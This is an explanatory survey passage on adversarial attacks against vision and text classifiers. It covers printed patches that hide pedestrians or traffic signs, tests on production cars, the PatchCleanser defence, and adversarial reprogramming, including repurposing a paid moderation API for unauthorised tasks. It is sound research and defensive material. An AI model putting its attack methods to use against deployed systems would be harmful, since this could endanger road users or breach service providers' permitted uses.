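In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé made a printable patch that hides the person holding it. People are harder to hide than stop signs because their clothes, poses and sizes vary more. Thys and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the patch at the centre of each person it found, and varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and noise. They minimised the detector's score for the person together with two printing penalties like those used for the glasses.

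YOLOv2 gives each box an objectness score, which measures how likely the box is to contain any object, and a separate score for each class. The researchers tried lowering one or both. The table shows how many of the originally detected people YOLOv2 still found.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Lowers both scores | 39.31% |
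| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

Lowering only the "person" score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch that lowered both the "person" and objectness scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. A patch that lowers objectness does not need to resemble any class.

These percentages come from digitally pasted patches. When Thys and colleagues held up a printed version, about 40 centimetres square, it generally worked on video, but they give no success rate. The patch had to be in the right place on the body, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. Liu and Yang's team, by contrast, reported nearly perfect transfer for DPatch, so success on one unseen detector is weak evidence of success on another.

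### A defence with a proof

Adversarial training against small perturbations is not designed to stop a patch, which can change a few pixels by any amount. Unlike other attacks, a patch occupies one region, so covering that region removes it. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is, and covering each possible location in turn gives many conflicting predictions, most of which the attacker may control.

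Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solve this with two rounds of masks. They choose a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The procedure works with any image classifier:

1. Classify the image once with each mask.
2. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each prediction that disagrees with the majority, keep its mask in place, and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the two-mask predictions agree with one another, return their label.
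4. If none of the minority predictions passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a picture of a dog as "cat". The label is "cat" under most masks, but "dog" under the mask that covers the patch. Adding any second mask to that image still gives "dog", so the procedure returns "dog". If some other mask happens to give "fox" while the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the label to "dog". The predictions then disagree, so the procedure rejects "fox".

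This reasoning becomes a proof if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A wrong label can't be unanimous in the first round, because one mask covers the patch and the classifier then gives the right label. A wrong minority label fails the second round for the same reason, while the right label always passes if it is in the minority. So no patch of the assumed size can change the answer for that image, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

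The masks must be larger than the patch, so that a small number of them can cover every possible patch position. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a patch covering 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. Six mask positions in each direction give 36 masks, and the paper's formula makes each one 64 pixels wide. Checking whether the guarantee holds for one image takes 666 predictions, 36 with a single mask and 630 with two different ones. Using fewer masks would reduce computation, but each would have to hide more of the image.

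On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, and for 62.1% it proved that no square patch covering 2% of the pixels could change its answer. Earlier defences with such proofs reached at most about 55% accuracy on unaltered images, mainly because they used networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture. PatchCleanser's main guarantee assumes a single square patch and a conservative estimate of its size. It would not cover a sticker that fills a large part of the picture, like the one Brown's team needed for the phone app.

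Other defences aim for better accuracy without a proof. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains ordinary sign classifiers with the help of vision-language models. In its physical test, the researchers used RP2 to design two printed bars that covered about 19% of a real "Speed Limit 35" sign. Four ordinary networks, each tested on photographs from four distances, recognised the sign in 6 of 16 cases. The networks trained with the new method recognised it in 12. The sample is tiny, and the researchers computed the patches on other models, leaving attacks on the defended network itself to future work.

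### Tests on real cars

Patches also work against traffic light detectors. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) trained patches to be printed and placed beneath the lights, including some that make a detector classify a red light as green. They demonstrated attacks in a laboratory with a mobile construction-site light, and outdoors in a test area with permanent lights.

A production car contains much more than a detector, and its manufacturer does not publish the model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, but a result from one system is weak evidence about others on the market.

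Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from popular US brands. They reproduced three published attacks, including RP2, that hide a sign from a detector, and computed each on two public detectors. They stuck the printed patches on stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove past at 5 mph, three times for each combination.

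Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 never worked. The other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring the same attacks between research models. One of these two combinations used RP2, whose reported transfer rate was only 18.9%, so an attack's success on research models was a poor predictor of which product it would fool.

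Wang and colleagues found one likely cause by showing a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds and then hiding it. Three of the four car models still retained the sign a minute later and cleared it only after driving past the sign's location, a behaviour the researchers call spatial memorisation. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once.

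Suppose the car makes ten independent attempts to detect a sign. A patch with a 90% chance of hiding the sign on each attempt has only a 35% chance of hiding it on all ten. A fake sign with just a 10% chance of fooling the car on each attempt has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once. Including this memory in the calculation lowered the success rates of some hiding attacks from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had the model's parameters.

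Memory of earlier sign detections cannot explain all the failed attacks, because every attack failed on the one car that lacked this feature, and the car that was fooled twice had it. The patches must often have failed to transfer to the cars' detectors.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported much more success making signs appear. Its attack, DiffSign, made commercial cars display a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs for each scenario. The researchers moved the car away after every run to clear its memory. Wang and colleagues' analysis would predict the higher success rate for false signs, but DiffSign also generates its patterns differently and the two studies used different driving tests, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to memory.

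## Elsayed et al. (2018): reprogramming a network through its input

The printed patch makes a classifier output "toaster" whatever else is in the picture, so the attacker knows the output in advance. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) wanted to obtain answers the attacker does not already have. Their attack makes a network perform a new task, such as counting the squares in a picture, although its owner trained it only to recognise objects. The attacker prepares the attack using examples with known answers, then uses the network to get answers for new pictures.

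Suppose the network computes a function f on large images, and the attacker wants to compute a function g on small ones. The attacker needs a conversion h_in that turns a small image x into a large one, and a conversion h_out that translates the network's label into an answer, so that

h_out(f(h_in(x))) = g(x)

for as many inputs as possible. Both conversions have to be cheap, because an attacker who could do the hard part of the task there would have no use for the network.

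### A frame and a list of labels

For ImageNet networks, the attacker puts the small image in the middle of a canvas of 299 by 299 pixels and fills the rest with a fixed pattern, the adversarial program P:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M), X_adv = X + P.

X is the small image surrounded by zeros, and W holds the numbers the attacker trains. The mask M is 0 where the small image sits and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The tanh function keeps the program between −1 and 1, the range of pixel values these networks accept. The mask is optional, and Elsayed and colleagues used it only to make the results easier to look at. A 28-by-28-pixel digit covers less than 1% of the canvas, which leaves 265,851 values for the program.

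For the output, the attacker writes a fixed list that assigns an ImageNet label to each answer. Elsayed and colleagues simply took the first ten labels, so "tench" means one square, "white shark" means three and "ostrich" means ten. To train the program, the attacker solves

minimise over W the average of −log P(ℓ_y | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²,

where y is the right answer for a training image, ℓ_y is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and λ sets a penalty that reduces overfitting. The network's parameters stay fixed. Using the finished program takes almost no computation on the attacker's side, who only has to paste in an image, submit it and look up the label.

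Most of this method comes from earlier attacks. The attacker follows input gradients, uses one pattern for every input, as in a universal perturbation, and puts no limit on how visible the pattern is, as with the patch. The new part is that the desired label depends on what the small image shows, so the program has to change how the network processes that image rather than just overpower it, as a universal perturbation or a patch does.

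### Why the network has to be non-linear

FGSM works best on linear models, but Elsayed and colleagues argue that reprogramming cannot work on them at all. Split the input into the data x and the program θ, and split the model's weights in the same way. The score is then

v_x · x + v_θ · θ.

The second term is the same for every x, so the program can shift the model's bias but cannot change the weights applied to the data.

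In the four-pixel classifier, let the first two pixels hold the data and the last two hold the program. The score is 4x₁ − 2x₂ + b, where b = x₃ + x₄ − 0.6 can be anything from −0.6 to 1.4. If each data pixel is either 0 or 1, there are four cases:

| Data (x₁, x₂) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | b | A or B, depending on the program |
| (1, 0) | 4 + b | A |
| (0, 1) | b − 2 | B |
| (1, 1) | 2 + b | A |

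No program can make this model report whether the second pixel is on, because (0, 1) and (1, 1) always get different labels.

Two rectified linear units are enough to remove the obstacle. Take a network that computes

max(0, x₁ + p₁) + max(0, x₂ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are program values. The program (0, −1) switches off the second unit, so the output is x₁. The program (−1, 0) switches off the first, so the output is x₂. The weights never change, but the program decides which of them matter.

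### Six networks

The counting task used 36-by-36-pixel images, each with one to ten squares in random positions on a grid. Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate program for each network and task. The table shows accuracy on new images. The networks in the last column had random weights instead of trained ones.

| Network | Counting squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Shuffled MNIST | MNIST, untrained network |
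|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% | 97.09% | 45.39% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% | 97.15% | 18.61% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% | 96.83% | 11.35% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% | 96.91% | 10.32% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% | 96.78% | 17.56% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% | 97.17% | 93.25% |

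The digit results are good but not remarkable for MNIST. A linear classifier trained directly on the digits gets about 92% right, and the convolutional network that Papernot's group attacked with JSMA got 99.41%. On CIFAR-10, the reprogrammed networks did about as well as typical networks without convolutional layers.

Shuffling the digits' pixels destroys every stroke and edge, yet it hardly changed the accuracy. Four of the six networks did better on shuffled digits than on ordinary ones, so the networks did not rely on any resemblance between digits and photographs. Shuffling makes no difference to a linear classifier either, but a linear classifier's accuracy is well below 97%, so the networks must have contributed some non-linear processing. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that knowledge carried over from ImageNet does not explain the attack, and that reprogramming should also work across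 quite different kinds of data.

They also reprogrammed an adversarially trained Inception V3 network, which then classified 97.52% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version. A provider therefore can't rely on adversarial training to prevent reprogramming. The result is little evidence about how well adversarial training protects against small perturbations, because the program filled 99% of the canvas with whatever values worked, and the digits were not the network's usual images.

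The results for untrained networks are harder to interpret. Four of the networks did little or no better than guessing, so Elsayed and colleagues inferred that the original training matters. They also suggested that random weights may be badly scaled, which would make the program hard to train. The untrained ResNet V2 50 scored 93.25%, which fits the second explanation better because it shows that at least one random network can do the task.

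Further tests with Inception V3 showed that a program can be inconspicuous. The network still classified digits, though less accurately, when the frame was very small or when the program's values were so limited that it was almost invisible. It also classified digits after Elsayed and colleagues shuffled each one together with its program, scaled both down and added them to an ordinary photograph.

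### Reprogramming text classifiers

Words can't be changed by adding small numbers to them, so the frame does not carry over to text. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) replaced it with a lookup table. The table swaps each token (a word or a letter) for one from the attacked model's vocabulary, based on a window of five neighbouring tokens. In one test, the table turned surnames into strings of words for a model that sorts questions by topic. "Murphy" became a meaningless string that included "world" and "city". The model labelled it a question about a location, the label that stood for "Scottish".

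With access to the model's parameters, the attack reached 83.50% to 99.66% accuracy across 15 combinations of model and task. An attacker who saw only the model's labels could train the table by trial and error, with a reward of +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. This method reached 68.56% to 94.96% accuracy.

A table this flexible might be solving the task by itself. To check, Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier with the same five-token window, and the white-box attack beat it in all 15 combinations. Untrained networks usually did much worse than trained ones. But the original training contributed very little in two cases where the new task was to judge the sentiment of Arabic tweets. The untrained networks reached 84.00% and 84.25%, less than three points below the same networks trained on English film reviews.

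### Reprogramming a model through its public interface

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, did the same for images without the model's parameters. Like ZOO, their method estimates gradients from the scores that a model returns, but it changes the whole program at once in a random direction U:

[f(W + βU) − f(W)] / β · U.

Here f is the loss and β is a small step. The method averages this estimate over q directions, so each training image needs q + 1 queries per step. Tsai and colleagues also mapped several ImageNet labels to each target class and averaged their probabilities. Choosing those labels by how often the network already assigned them to images of each class, instead of at random, raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points.

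They wanted a way to learn from scarce medical data, so they compared the method with fine-tuning, the usual practice of adjusting a trained network's parameters for a new task. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Task | Program, scores only | Program, with parameters | Fine-tuning | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, from brain scans | 70.33% | 72.99% | 52.88% | 51.55% |
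| Diabetic eye disease | 79.33% | 80.48% | 76.63% | 73.44% |
| Skin lesions | 81.71% | 82.05% | 76.90% | 72.10% |

The 17-point lead on autism is less impressive than it looks because fine-tuning barely beat guessing there, making it a weak baseline. A method designed for that data had already reached 69.40%. None of the methods used data augmentation, which normally helps when images are scarce.

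Tsai and colleagues then reprogrammed commercial services. Clarifai's content-moderation model, which normally detects content such as gore and nudity, classified the autism scans with 67.32% accuracy after 23,800 queries that cost $23.04. On eye disease, it reached 72.75% accuracy at a cost of $31.68. That accuracy is slightly below that of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on twice as many images.

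### When reprogramming fails

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, found that a network trained on one kind of digit can be hard to reprogram for another. A small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits reached only 19.1% accuracy when reprogrammed for MNIST, while networks trained on ImageNet photographs reached over 90%.

To explain this, they treated the program as a universal perturbation and the loss as roughly linear. If g is the input gradient averaged over all the training images, the best program whose values lie between −1 and 1 is −sign(g), and it lowers the loss by

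|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|.

This is FGSM applied to many images at once. If brightening a pixel raises the loss on one image and lowers it on another, their gradients cancel and the average gradient shrinks. Zheng and colleagues measure how much remains by dividing the size of the average gradient by the average size of the individual images' gradients. They call this ratio gradient alignment, and it is 100% when nothing cancels.

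| Trained on | New task | Network | Alignment before training the program | Alignment after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 18.4% | 21.1% | 98.1% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | EfficientNet | 17.5% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 13.6% | 11.3% | 46.0% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | Small network | 16.4% | 13.6% | 45.3% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | Small network | 92.8% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
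| Nothing | MNIST | EfficientNet | 4.0% | 3.4% | 11.8% |

Across all 14 tasks, the correlation between accuracy and alignment after training was 0.98. Alignment before training had no significant correlation with accuracy. This limits the measure's usefulness, because an attacker who has already trained the program can test its accuracy directly. Englert and Lazić (2022) make the same objection in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*.

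The fifth row also shows the limits of a linear account. Before reprogramming, a network typically puts nearly all the new images into one or a few classes. If every gradient then pushes away from the same class, alignment is very high, but following the shared direction would only shift a bias, which Elsayed et al. argue is not enough.

The size of the frame mattered less. Cutting it from 224 to 64 pixels across lowered the accuracy of ImageNet networks on the two digit tasks from 90.1–98.1% to 70.6–89.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works when the network has learned a complicated function and the new task is simple. Even a large network may learn only a simple function from a small, simple dataset.

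### Random networks after all

Englert and Lazić proved that networks with random weights can in principle be reprogrammed. They studied networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and a task with two classes. Each class has a fixed pattern of positive and negative values, the second pattern is the first with its signs flipped, and every example is a noisy copy of its class's pattern. On average, some hidden units push the output towards the right answer and others push it towards the wrong one. The program in the proof leaves the helpful units alone and gives each unhelpful one a negative bias, which reduces its contribution, like the switching-off in the two-unit example above. Setting the biases means solving one linear equation per hidden unit, which is possible when the network has at least as many inputs as hidden units. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy can come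 arbitrarily close to 100%.

They also proved that training can make a network harder to reprogram. On certain easily separated data, long training leaves every active hidden unit pointing in one of two directions, so a program has few distinct features to use. For some new tasks, even the best program's accuracy then falls towards chance. This fits the failures of networks trained only on digits, though the proof covers much simpler networks and data.

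In their experiments, Englert and Lazić followed up the suspicion about bad scaling. The networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages recorded during training. In an untrained network these layers hold default values and do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed a single batch of 50 random-noise images through each network to set the averages, then froze everything and trained a program. Instead of framing the digit, they enlarged it to fill the image and blended it in faintly, at 4.6% of the total. Four of their networks have the same names as ones in the 2018 study:

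| Network | Trained (2018) | Untrained (2018) | Untrained, with averages set (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

Blending may account for part of the improvement, since it worked better than framing in these tests. Either way, the random networks' low scores in 2018 were mostly not due to a lack of capacity. Training on ImageNet still helps, since the trained networks outperform a linear classifier trained on the digits, while the random ones only about match it.

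### From attack to adaptation

Most recent papers drop the word "adversarial" and call the technique model reprogramming. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025) describes it as a way to transfer a model to new tasks without changing the model, and lists uses with vision, graph, sound and language models. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) says the technique is practical because it trains few parameters, does not depend on the model's architecture, and does not risk making the model forget what it knew. In *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) group it with prompt tuning, which trains extra inputs to a model's internal layers, and with the written instructions and examples given to language models. In their view, all of these exploit the same sensitivity to input that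 makes adversarial examples possible.

Later work has cast doubt on how much the trained pattern contributes. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) left the pattern untrained and improved how they read the network's output. Their method records all 1,000 scores that the network gives each training image, then computes the average scores for each new class and how the scores vary within classes. It builds a linear classifier from these figures in one pass through the data. They tested it on 12 datasets with ResNet-18, against methods that trained a pattern for 200 passes.

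| Method | Pattern trained? | Average accuracy, frame | Average accuracy, overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random list of labels, as in 2018 | Yes | 27.2% | Not reported |
| Best earlier mapping without gradients | Yes | 46.7% | 50.7% |
| Trained linear layer on the output | Yes | 56.3% | 60.8% |
| Li and colleagues | No | 68.6% | 69.1% |

The overlay column, where the pattern covers the whole picture, is the fairer comparison, because the frame tests gave the new method larger pictures on some datasets. The first row also shows that the 2018 experiments were well suited to a fixed list of labels. With such a list, ResNet-18 reaches 73.5% on house numbers and 63.0% on CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, but only 11.0% on 102 kinds of flower and 0.9% on car models.

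Patterns still matter for images unlike those the network was trained on. With an overlay, the new method got 60.6% on house numbers and 75.9% on traffic signs, compared with 83.7% and 89.5% for the trained linear layer. Training the pattern for 20 passes raised the method's scores to 84.7% and 84.5%. For ordinary photographs, much of what earlier programs did seems to have been compensating for a crude translation of the labels. Li and colleagues still call their method "reprogramming", but without a trained pattern it is a small classifier that takes the network's scores as input.

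### Whether it is still an attack

Elsayed and colleagues warned that someone might make a photo service's classifier solve the picture puzzles that keep bots from opening accounts, or use a model for work its provider considers unethical. The theft of computing power is the weaker of these worries. Training the MNIST program for Inception V3 took 60,000 steps of 400 images each, or 24 million forward and backward passes, and an attacker with the parameters could run the network without the service anyway. For a task like digit recognition, the same labelled examples would train a small network that is more accurate and takes very little computation to run. Tsai and colleagues worked without the parameters but paid the normal price for every query, so they bypassed the provider's choice of what the model is for without stealing computation.

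*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) still treats the technique as theft and proposes a defence for online services. The defence converts each query into a short list of numbers and compares it with the same user's earlier queries. It blocks the account if the nearest ones are too close, as they are when an attacker estimates gradients. Zheng and colleagues report that the defence was weaker but still effective when the attacker prepared the program on a substitute model and sent only the queries needed to adjust it. The defence mainly forces the attacker to keep opening new accounts.

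The word "attack" describes the user's lack of permission better than it describes the method, because the same program can be theft on one model and routine engineering on another. Nearly all the recent work uses models that the researchers are free to adapt, so it isn't an attack in this sense. Using a restricted service for a purpose its provider has prohibited is still an attack, even if the user pays for every query.
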